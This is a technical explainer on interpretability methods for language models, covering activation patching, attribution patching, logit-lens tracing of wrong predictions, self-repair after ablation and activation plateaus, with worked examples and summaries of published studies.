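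High attention entropy alone isn't evidence of conflict. Takmaz and colleagues note that a head may spread its attention simply to gather information. Two positions with equal weights may also have nearly identical value vectors, so there is no conflict between them. Low entropy isn't reliable evidence of certainty either, because a head can put almost all its attention on the first token and contribute almost nothing. Attention entropy is most useful for comparing the same head across closely matched texts and for choosing which heads to ablate.

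## Using activation patching to test what causes a prediction

Ablating a head removes everything it contributes, so a drop in performance doesn't show which part of the contribution mattered. A head that helps complete "The Colosseum is in" might carry the landmark's identity, the fact that the sentence is about a location, or just the fact that the sentence is in English. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching over ablation in most situations because patching lets researchers change one of these and hold the others fixed.

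### The procedure and a worked example

Researchers start with a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in". They then run the model three times:

1. They run the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. They run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. They run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its value from the clean run. The later layers compute their outputs from the altered value.

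If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

Both prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. Counting words isn't enough, because one word can be several tokens. *PatchLens* notes, for example, that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four.

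To measure the effect, researchers often use the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.0 after patching. The patch has then closed three quarters of the gap:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2.0 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = 0.75$$

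A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Recovery can also be negative or greater than 1.

Researchers usually repeat the patch at every layer and position. Some results are trivial. Patching the embeddings of all the landmark's tokens gives a recovery of 1 because it is the same as running the other prompt. Patching the last position after the last layer also gives 1, because the model computes its output from that vector. The patches in between show at which layers the information leaves the landmark's position and reaches the end of the prompt.

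### Patching in either direction

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean value is necessary to maintain it. The answers can differ, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a component C that reads from components A and B:

| | Clean into corrupted | Corrupted into clean |
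|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | Only C restores the answer | A, B and C each break it |
| C needs either A or B | A, B and C each restore the answer | Only C breaks it |

A component may be sufficient to restore a prediction even if it did little of the computation behind it. In another of their invented examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer uses the combination to produce "Prize". Copying the neuron's clean activation into a run on random words is enough to restore "Prize", because that activation already reflects what the earlier layers computed from the clean prompt.

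Backup components cause the opposite problem. If other heads take over when researchers corrupt one head, that head looks less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A sweep would still detect the original head, but would show less than a third of its true effect.

### Choosing the corrupted prompt

Patching can only locate what differs between the prompts. If one prompt is a question about which country Angela Merkel leads and the other is the same question about Joe Biden, the components that detect a question about political leaders behave the same way in both runs. Patching won't reveal them, so it helps to try several corrupted prompts.

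Some researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens instead of replacing the tokens. They then don't need to find a matching prompt, but the choice of method can change the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, patching five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with replaced tokens. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On arithmetic tasks in another model, noise sometimes gave the smaller effect.

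Adding noise may produce activations the model never encounters in normal use. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like Dahiya and Blondin's, which mention John twice and should end in "Mary". One early head normally attends from the second "John" to the first, which helps the model avoid repeating the name. Noise largely destroyed this attention pattern, and the head then appeared harmful on two of three metrics. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens instead, because the corrupted prompt is then still an ordinary sentence.

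### Choosing a metric

The same patch can look more or less successful depending on the metric. The table uses the logit differences from the worked example and assumes that "Paris" and "Rome" are the only tokens in the vocabulary.

| Metric | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
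| KL divergence from the clean output (nats) | 0 | 1.07 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| "Paris" ranks first | yes | no | yes | 1 |

Measuring effects in probability makes changes look larger near the point where the answer flips and smaller elsewhere. Adding 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of "Paris" by 46 percentage points if the difference starts at −1, but by less than 2 points if it starts at 4. Rank is even coarser, because only the component that pushes the answer over the threshold appears to have an effect.

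The logit difference is closer to the model's own arithmetic, because components add their contributions to the residual stream. However, it can make damage look like recovery. The corrupted run gives "Rome" the higher logit, so a patch that scrambles the model might move the difference from −1 to 0, for a recovery of 0.25. Checking each answer's log-probability separately reveals the damage, because in a full vocabulary both answers would lose probability to other tokens. KL divergence also detects it, but includes changes unrelated to the question.

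The choice of metric affected which heads Zhang and Nanda identified in GPT-2 Small. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they replaced names in the prompt, they found one of two heads known to work against the correct name using probability, and both using the logit difference. With either metric, they found at most one of the three heads that copy the correct name to the output, so patching heads one at a time can miss central parts of a mechanism whatever the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda advise calculating several metrics and trusting the logit difference most when they disagree.

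### Whole vectors, paths and cached keys

It makes sense to patch whole residual-stream vectors first, then the outputs of individual heads and MLPs. These patches still may not show the path by which a component affects the answer. Suppose patching head A changes the answer, and a later component B takes A's output as input. A might affect the answer only through B, or it might affect the answer directly while B adjusts the strength of that effect. Patching A and B separately can give the same results in both cases.

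Path patching distinguishes component A's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effects. It replaces A's output only where one chosen component reads it, so every other component still receives the original value. If the answer changes when only the final read-out receives the new value, A has a direct effect.

Researchers can also replace the cached attention keys and values for a word. This changes the information later positions can get from the word without changing the text. Researchers can use this to test whether a model still relies on an interpretation after the text has ruled it out.

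### Estimating patches from gradients

An exact sweep needs a separate run for every component, which is impractical for thousands of sparse autoencoder features. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass, using the slope of the metric $m$ with respect to each activation:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the current activation and $a'$ is its replacement. The estimate assumes that the slope is constant from $a$ to $a'$, so it fails when the slope changes a lot. For example, suppose the metric is an attention weight equal to $1/(1 + e^{-a})$. At $a = 6$, the weight is almost 1 and the slope is only 0.0025, so the estimated effect of moving to $a' = -2$ is $-8 \times 0.0025 = -0.02$, while the true effect is $-0.88$.

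Researchers often improve the estimate by averaging the slope over several points between the two values. This takes more runs, but the number of runs doesn't grow with the number of features. They can then run exact patches on the features with the largest estimates. They should also include a sample of features with small estimates, because testing only the largest would have missed the example above.

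### Garden-path sentences in Pythia-70m

Garden-path sentences lead the reader to an interpretation that a later word overturns. In "After the politician signed the bill was", most readers first take "the bill" as the object of "signed", until "was" shows that it begins the main clause. Language models also assign such words low probability, or high surprise. For one type of garden path, *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) reports that GPT-2's surprise is on average about 4 bits (2.8 nats) higher than in an unambiguous version of the sentence.

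Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied what happens inside the model just before the decisive word. For each ambiguous beginning, they wrote two versions of the same token length whose verbs allow only one reading:

| Ambiguous beginning | Verb for the object reading | Verb for the subject reading | Next token that fits each reading |
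|---|---|---|---|
| After the politician signed the bill | rejected | arrived | comma / "was" |
| The guitarist knew the song | wrote | said | full stop / "was" |

The metric was the difference between the two tokens' probabilities. On the ambiguous versions, Pythia-70m favoured the object reading for the politician sentences and the subject reading for the guitarist sentences.

Hanna and Mueller then used attribution patching, with slopes averaged over ten steps, to estimate the effect of setting each sparse autoencoder feature to zero. They found 65 influential features for the politician sentences and 155 for the guitarist sentences, and labelled them by hand. Most of the lower-layer features detected single words, such as "the", with no obvious connection to either reading. Several upper-layer features tracked grammar. One was active at possible ends of subordinate clauses, another on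 the subjects of clauses that follow verbs like "knew", and a third on objects.

The researchers tested these labels by changing the features during a run. For the politician sentences, they set subject features to a high value and object features to zero at "bill", and moved the end of the clause from "bill" back to "signed". The model then favoured "was". For the guitarist sentences, the opposite changes made it favour the object reading. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result held on nearly 16,000 further sentences. This isn't strictly patching, because the researchers chose the values instead of copying them from another run.

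The features are only part of the mechanism. When Hanna and Mueller removed all features except these and those in the embedding and first layer, the model's preference fell to 20% of its normal strength for the guitarist sentences. For the politician sentences it rose to 3.48 times normal, probably because the selection missed many features that favour the object reading.

### Does the model keep both readings?

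Pythia-70m seems to represent both readings of an ambiguous sentence before the decisive word appears. More than half of the features for each reading were active on the ambiguous sentences. Probes trained to predict grammatical relations also gave both readings some probability. This is weaker evidence, because the probes also did this for most of the unambiguous sentences.

To find out what happens after a model reads a temporarily ambiguous sentence, Hanna and Mueller asked comprehension questions. For example, after "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the correct answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no. Pythia-70m scored 50%, no better than chance, so they switched to Gemma-2-2b, which answered 71% to 83% correctly. If the model repaired its first reading, its answers should depend on the grammar features it had used earlier, whereas analysing the sentence again from scratch should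 produce new features.

They found little sign of either. The features behind the answers barely overlapped with the earlier ones (0% and 0.2%), and changing the earlier features had little effect on accuracy. Many of the most influential features had nothing to do with grammar and just promoted "Yes". However, the grammar features identified in Gemma accounted for only 7% and 23% of its original preference, so the method could easily have missed features that both tasks share. The questions also test only one way an abandoned reading could matter.

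### The abandoned reading in larger models

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested whether the abandoned reading affects the next sentence. Ding gave the models "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by the start of a second sentence, such as "While the nurse washed", and measured how strongly they preferred "washed the baby," which makes the baby the object, to "washed, the baby". To separate the effect of the abandoned reading from the effects of the missing comma and the verb, Ding subtracted the results for sentences with a comma after the verb and for sentences with "slept" in place of "hunted".

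The abandoned reading raised the preference for an object by 0.72 nats on average across 22 models, about three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the deer really is the object.

The initial reading could persist because "ran" can't change the activations of the earlier words "the deer". When the model processes later text, it can attend to these activations or to those of the main clause, which were computed after the correction. Ding used patching to test which activations the model relies on, in nine models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters. Ding replaced the activations of "the deer" at every layer with those from the version with a comma, where the deer is already the subject, so that the model used the replaced keys and values when processing the next sentence.

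Replacing the activations for "the deer" left 37% of the effect on average. In Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the confidence intervals ruled out more than about 22% of the effect remaining. Replacing the activations for the main clause left the effect unchanged on average. In two models, replacing "the deer" only in the upper half of the network did not change the effect, which suggests that the effect comes from the lower and middle layers.

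The surprise at "ran" also affected later predictions. When Ding kept the beginning of the first sentence fixed and varied its continuation, a more surprising correction made the model expect an object less strongly in a later garden path. This happened in three of five models, and patching traced the adaptation to the main clause. These models therefore carry forward both the failed interpretation and something that scales with the size of the failure, though the experiment doesn't show that they represent surprise as a separate quantity.

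These results don't contradict Hanna and Mueller's. Ding also asked comprehension questions and found that lingering misreadings in the answers were not positively related to the effect on the next sentence.

### Activations the model would never produce

Every patch mixes two runs, so even activations copied from ordinary text can form an unnatural combination. Values that researchers choose by hand are more likely to do so. When Hanna and Mueller pushed Gemma-2-2b towards the object reading of the guitarist sentences, the full stop became more likely than "was", as they had intended. But the probability of the full stop was only 0.4%, and that of "was" had fallen to about one in a billion. Almost all the probability had gone to other tokens, which comparing only these two would not have shown.

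A useful control is to patch in activations that should make no difference. Ding replaced the activations of "the deer" with ones from the same garden-path sentence preceded by "It was a quiet morning." The deer was still the object at that point, and 70% to 111% of the effect remained. The larger drop with the comma version must therefore come mainly from the change of reading rather than from the replacement itself.

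### Subspaces and dormant pathways

Researchers often want to patch a single direction instead of a whole vector, because a direction is more likely to correspond to one concept. For a unit vector $v$, they change only how far the activation extends along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h\big)\,v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that activation patching can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't use. In the paper's toy network, an input $x$ produces three activations, $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second plus the third, so the network returns $x$. The first activation varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

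Suppose the input is 1 and the source input is 5. The direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ combines the two activations that normally don't affect the output. Patching along it changes $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had been 5. The difference in the first activation has changed the second from 0 to 2, activating what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

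A similar case occurred in GPT-2 Small on a task with two names. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired output. In an MLP layer that seemed to contribute little to the task, patching along the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP activation increased it by 8%. The check is to remove the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. That part can't affect the output, so removing it should not change a sound result, but here the effect fell to 13.5%. The effect of a direction in the residual stream fell much less under the equivalent check, from 140.7% to 127.5%.

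Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. One difficulty is that the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" in the toy network depend on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the coordinates can make the illusory direction the one that carries the signal, but answer that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. They also consider an alternative description, in which the MLP contains two active directions that normally cancel, but find it implausible because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would need such a pair.

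Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, provide a test that doesn't depend on settling this dispute. They prove that the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a vector approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole vector. So patching one part can have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest has an opposite effect. In the toy network the sum is exact. Patching $v$ adds 4 to the output, patching the third activation adds another 4, and patching the remaining direction, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, subtracts 4. The total is 4, the same as patching the whole vector.

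Training can favour such directions because common objectives keep rewarding larger effects. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way on movie reviews moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Across fourteen models, changing only the objective, so that training aimed to match the effect of replacing the whole input, brought the learned effect close to that target. By this standard, the effect of even Makelov and colleagues' successful direction looks somewhat inflated, since patching the full residual stream gave 123.6%. Researchers who report a learned direction should therefore also patch the whole vector at the same place, and they shouldn't treat an effect larger than the whole vector's as stronger evidence that the direction carries the concept.

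## Following a wrong prediction through the layers

Activation patching can show which activations a wrong answer depends on, but a full sweep has to test every layer and position. Plotting the scores of the right and wrong answers at each layer narrows the search by showing roughly where the wrong answer starts to score higher than the right one.

### Tracing the margin between two answers

Suppose a model reads "The bridge is safe. Should we cross it?" and should answer "yes". A matched prompt says "not safe" and calls for "no". At each layer $\ell$, the margin $m(\ell)$ is the lens's logit for "yes" minus its logit for "no", and we compare the two prompts' margins:

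$$D(\ell) = m_{\text{safe}}(\ell) - m_{\text{not safe}}(\ell)$$

The values below are invented.

| Depth | Margin for "safe" | Margin for "not safe" | Difference $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +0.4 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| 75% | +1.2 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| 100% | +3.0 | −2.0 | +5.0 |

At the output, the model gets both prompts right, and the difference is 3 − (−2) = 5. Halfway through the layers, the difference is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, so the word "not" has made "yes" more likely at that depth, a temporary preference for the wrong answer. The difference takes its final sign somewhere between 50% and 75% of the depth.

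When tracing an answer error, we should plot the margin for the failing prompt as well as the difference between the two margins. At 75%, the difference already has the right sign, but "yes" still leads for the unsafe bridge. If the final margins were +3 and +1, the difference would be +2, and the model would still answer "yes" to both questions.

### A lean towards the wrong answer in the middle layers

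*Wrong Before Right*, a July 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Jiaqi Deng, applies this method to 278 prompt pairs, of which 200 swap a value, 48 add an explicit negation and 30 change a permission. Deng reduces each curve to two numbers. One is the "wrong-dip", the furthest the curve goes to the wrong side between 25% and 90% of the depth. The other is the last depth at which the curve's sign does not match the output. In the bridge example, these would be 0.6 and 50%.

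The study covers 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The models answered at least 97% of the pairs correctly, but their middle layers often favoured the wrong answer first.

A lens could produce such a dip by misreading the middle layers, so Deng also copied middle-layer vectors into runs on a neutral prompt and let the remaining layers finish the computation. In a test with all 278 pairs on twelve Qwen2.5 models, the transplanted vectors pushed the output towards the wrong token. This is better evidence than a lens readout because the model's own layers decode the vector. It still doesn't show what the model was about to answer in the original run, because later layers in that run could attend to the word "not", which the neutral prompt doesn't contain.

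The transplants also showed that the lenses were unreliable. For Llama-3-8B, the raw logit lens gave a dip of 0.72, while the transplants gave 0.023, about thirty times less. A tuned lens trained on the task's own prompts erred in the opposite direction, shrinking the dip, but the dip returned with a tuned lens trained on general text. Deng concludes that the first tuned lens had learned to remove the effect. This is plausible because a tuned lens is trained to match the final output, which was nearly always right here. The paper therefore relies on transplants to compare model families.

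### Differences between model families

Deng compared each base model with the version trained to follow instructions. A positive number in the table means the instruct model had the larger dip, as measured by transplants.

| Model | Change in dip | Paired $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | 9.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | 7.29 |
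| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | 5.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | 9.37 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.058 | 3.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | −2.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | −1.29 |

The increase in the larger Qwen2.5 models is clear, but the reversal in Llama is much less certain because its $t$ of −2.31 is significant on its own but would not be after a standard correction for nine comparisons. The table shows that instruction training doesn't always deepen the dip.

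A second comparison suggests a similar difference between model families. Deng trained a Qwen2.5 and a Llama-3 model of similar size to give reversed answers, and both reached 100% accuracy. In Qwen, the sign settled later than in the base model (at 64% of the depth instead of 52%), and a large dip remained in the middle layers. In Llama, it settled slightly earlier (at 41% instead of 44%). Deng interprets this to mean that Qwen kept its old preference and learned to correct it in late layers, while Llama's middle layers changed.

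### Removing the late layers

If late layers correct a wrong preference, weakening them should bring the errors back. Deng multiplied the contributions of the last 15% of layers by 0.5, 0.25 or 0, where 0 means those layers add nothing to the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the 278 pairs fell only from 0.98 to 0.95. Among the third of items with the largest dips, however, 11.0% flipped to the wrong answer, compared with 0% of the third with the smallest dips. On a second task, which required tracking who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%.

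The 11.0% is about ten items. The model still answered nearly nine in ten of the high-dip items correctly without the layers that were supposed to correct its wrong preference. Most of the correction must happen earlier, or the wrong preference was never strong enough to decide the answer.

Deng compressed different parts of the models to test whether high-dip items are fragile under any kind of damage. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, simplifying the late MLPs flipped high-dip items three to four times as often as low-dip ones. Deng found no significant relationship between dip and flipping after simplifying the middle MLPs or storing all weights at lower precision. This supports a special role for late layers. However, pruning the middle layers of two larger models also affected high-dip items more, so the dip seems to mark sensitivity to lost structure in general as well as dependence on the last layers.

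Deng also cut the dip by 67% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 70% in the 7B model by fine-tuning with a penalty on middle-layer margins that favoured the wrong answer. Fine-tuning on the answers alone increased the dip, from 0.129 to 0.360 in the smaller model. Both methods reached almost perfect accuracy on held-out prompts, so the difference did not show up in accuracy.

The evidence comes from a single-author preprint that does not seem to have been independently replicated yet, and most results rest on one random seed. The core tests use two kinds of artificial prompt with one-token answers. When models wrote free answers to 96 more natural questions, removing the late layers flipped 50% of high-dip items and 36% of low-dip ones, but the difference was not significant. It was significant when Deng scored complete answer phrases instead (48% against 0% in Qwen2.5-7B).

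### Later layers that overwrite a correct answer

An earlier study, *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), found that late layers did the opposite. The researchers gave models a series of labelled examples followed by a new item to classify. In some prompts, all the labels were wrong in a consistent way. For example, every vegetable might be labelled "sport". The researchers used the logit lens to find the highest-scoring label at each layer.

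Prompts with true labels and prompts with false labels gave similar accuracy in the early layers. They diverged at the paper's "critical layer", which in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J lay between layers 13 and 14 for nearly every dataset. After it, accuracy rose with true labels and fell with false ones. Setting everything after layer 16 to zero raised GPT-J's accuracy under false labels from 37.4% to 47.7% and lowered accuracy under true labels by only 1.5 percentage points. Under false labels, zeroing only the late attention heads raised accuracy to 47.6%, while zeroing only the late MLPs raised it to 38.0%.

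Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that copy the false labels. On a toy dataset, they picked the five heads in GPT-J that attended most strongly to the labels of earlier items in the same class as the new one. Removing these five, about 1% of all heads, narrowed the accuracy gap between true and false labels by an average of 38.9% across 14 other datasets. Removing random heads had little effect. The result was weaker in the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, where zeroing the late layers raised accuracy by less than one standard error.

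It's debatable whether the late layers are making a mistake here, because the final answer is wrong about the world but follows the pattern in the prompt. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes a more recent case that is easier to call an error. When three models count repeated tokens, a single MLP 85% to 93% of the way through the layers overwrites the correct count with a wrong one. Finding a layer that contributes to an error doesn't guarantee a way to fix it, though. Zeroing one earlier layer that the error depended on changed the wrong answer from 8 to 16 on some prompts, but never to the correct 10.

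### Errors that start early or arrive with the answer

Some errors seem to be present from the beginning. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, studied Qwen3-Omni, which can process sound. They gave it each clip twice, once as audio and once as a caption the model had written itself. For a roaring sound, the model answered "lion" from the audio and "wolf" from the caption.

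The researchers traced 73 clips that the model got right from the audio but wrong from the caption. In the caption runs, the wrong concept took the lead at a median depth of 12%, and by 20% depth in 58.9% of cases. They conclude that the model typically settles on a plausible wrong concept early and never revises it.

Two features of the study weaken this conclusion. The sample contains only wrong final answers, so it could not include early errors that later layers corrected. The 12% estimate also comes from the layers where the logit lens is least reliable, as Fan and colleagues point out. In another of their tests, the lens's top option at the early layers was correct 41.0% of the time with the real clip and 38.0% with silence. An early lead for "wolf" could therefore partly reflect a built-in preference that does not depend on the clip.

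Errors can also show up at the same depth as the rest of the answer. In *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise English news articles in other languages. They used the logit lens to track invented entities, which appeared in the model's summary but in neither the article nor the reference summary. In Qwen3.5-2B, the probability of these entities began to rise around layer 20 and jumped at layer 23, where words in the target language also emerged.

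This may reflect the lens more than the errors, since correct words become readable at that depth too. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) similarly finds that wrong and correct signs in mathematics rise at the same late layers. Details that a summary left out had a probability near zero at every layer, so a plot of probability by layer can't show where the model lost them.

### Telling the patterns apart

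A lens curve suggests which pattern is present, and interventions can confirm it. The table gives the result each pattern predicts.

| Pattern | Leading answer, middle to output | Output after transplanting the middle state | Removing the late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late correction | wrong to right | wrong | more errors |
| Late overwriting | right to wrong | right | fewer errors |
| Early error, never revised | wrong throughout | wrong | little change |

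The sample has to include both right and wrong final answers. Deng's models were nearly always right, so there was almost no chance to observe overwriting, while Fan and colleagues' sample excludes late correction by design. Their findings are therefore compatible, and a single model could show all three patterns on different prompts. Nobody has reported how often each pattern occurs in one unselected set of questions, measured with the same method.

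Locating an error also requires finding the token where it arises, because it may start at one token and reach the answer from there. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies how fine-tuning changes models' judgements of whether a statement is true. It combines the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of another, and swaps states at chosen tokens. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning changed how the model represented the statement itself. In Apertus, states from the statement transferred at most 23% of the fine-tuned model's advantage, while states from the tokens after it transferred 96% at layer 10. Both changes reach the answer by the middle of the network, so a reader could easily miss the difference in a plot of the last position alone.

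### Self-repair

Backup components can hide the effect of an ablation, as they can in patching. Researchers call this self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed it in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model completing factual statements. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output from another prompt, a later attention layer contributed more to the original answer, and late MLPs that normally lowered the answer's logit lowered it less.

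McGrath and colleagues found that, in most layers, ablating a component did less harm than its direct contribution alone would account for. One would expect at least that much harm, because ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect on it:

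$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The ablation alone therefore understates the head's direct contribution by more than half. Self-repair occurred in many later heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the head was removed.

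Part of this requires no reaction from any head or neuron. Removing a head often shortens the residual-stream vector, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller factor ($S'$ instead of $S$) and scales up everything that remains, the reverse of what entropy neurons do:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the lost contribution. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

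Another part comes from components that normally counteract the ablated one, as copy suppression counteracts copying heads. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of the effect, but these neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

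### Whether self-repair involves an error signal

Neither mechanism above requires the model to detect the damage and respond to it, although the name suggests that it does. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) goes further and argues that compensation never switches on, because a later component always responds in proportion to its input and an ablation is just one large change to that input. A full ablation can't distinguish this from a dedicated repair mechanism, because it tests only one size of change. Scaling a head's output down in steps could, since a proportional response would grow steadily, while the response would jump if a repair mechanism switched on.

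Rushing and Nanda discuss a more interesting possibility, the iterative inference hypothesis, which treats the residual stream at each layer as a guess at the next token that the following layers improve. If an earlier head has already made a particular improvement, a later head with the same ability doesn't make it again. If researchers remove the earlier head, the later head makes the improvement instead. Rushing and Nanda found some support for this in GPT-2 Medium, where one head contributed less when they added its own output to its input in advance. But induction heads don't seem to have such backups, which counts against the hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is right, the later head would be responding to a guess that still lacks the improvement, rather than to a token that turned out to be surprising.

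The capacity to compensate can run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one after another. The backup heads' net contribution grew, while copy suppression fell almost to zero, leaving little suppression to release if more heads were removed.

A small effect from an ablation is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. When Fan and colleagues skipped single layers of Qwen3-Omni, skipping any interior layer lowered accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, while skipping the first lowered it by 65. The model can therefore do without any one interior layer, though these layers may still contribute when present. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes removing the main components first and then testing which others have become important. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the normalisation factor fixed and avoiding zero ablation, which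 changes the length of the vector most. Removing the whole top of the network, as Deng did, largely avoids the problem because only the final normalisation remains to compensate.

### Activation plateaus

Small disturbances to a model's activations also have little effect on its output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the vector after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output barely changed at first, then changed sharply over a short stretch. Researchers call the flat part an activation plateau. These plateaus don't appear in untrained models, and their edges become sharper with training and in larger models.

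A plateau could be a by-product of training or a sign that the network actively removes noise. The theory of superposition gives a reason to expect noise removal. In this theory, models represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles, and each active feature slightly activates others. A network that computes with such features has to suppress this interference but not the features themselves. So it should be more sensitive to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of several.

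### A test for feature-specific error correction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, published in June 2026. They rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length constant, so that the effect couldn't come from a longer vector. They then measured how far the activation near the top of the network moved, and took the median over 30 short text fragments. The angle at which this median crossed a set threshold marks the edge of the plateau.

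They then repeated the measurement for mixtures of two directions. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the angles at which each direction alone reaches the edge, and let $\varphi$ set the mixture, from 0° for only the first direction to 90° for only the second. The researchers fitted the exponent $p$ in

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

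where $\alpha$ is the angle at which the mixture reaches the edge. Suppose each direction alone gets there at 30°. If $p = 2$, an equal mixture also gets there at 30°, and neither direction is special. As $p$ grows, the mixture needs a larger rotation, up to 45° if the two directions act completely independently. A value above 2 is what the theory requires, because a response with $p = 2$ can't favour more directions than the stream has dimensions.

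In Gemma-2-9B, the results depended on where the directions came from:

| Source of the directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that differ in one concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Search for directions with a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Directions of greatest variation in the activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
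| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The last three rows are controls. The differences between unrelated prompts are the strictest, because the researchers built these directions like those in the first row but without a shared concept. When they gradually rotated concept directions towards random ones, $p$ fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. For concept directions, $p$ also stayed above 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, and when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold or the type of text.

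The effect is consistent but small. At the median $p$ for concept directions, 2.3, the equal mixture in the example would reach the edge at about 31.5° instead of 30°. The true effect may be larger, since the tested directions only approximate the model's features. In a small network with known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

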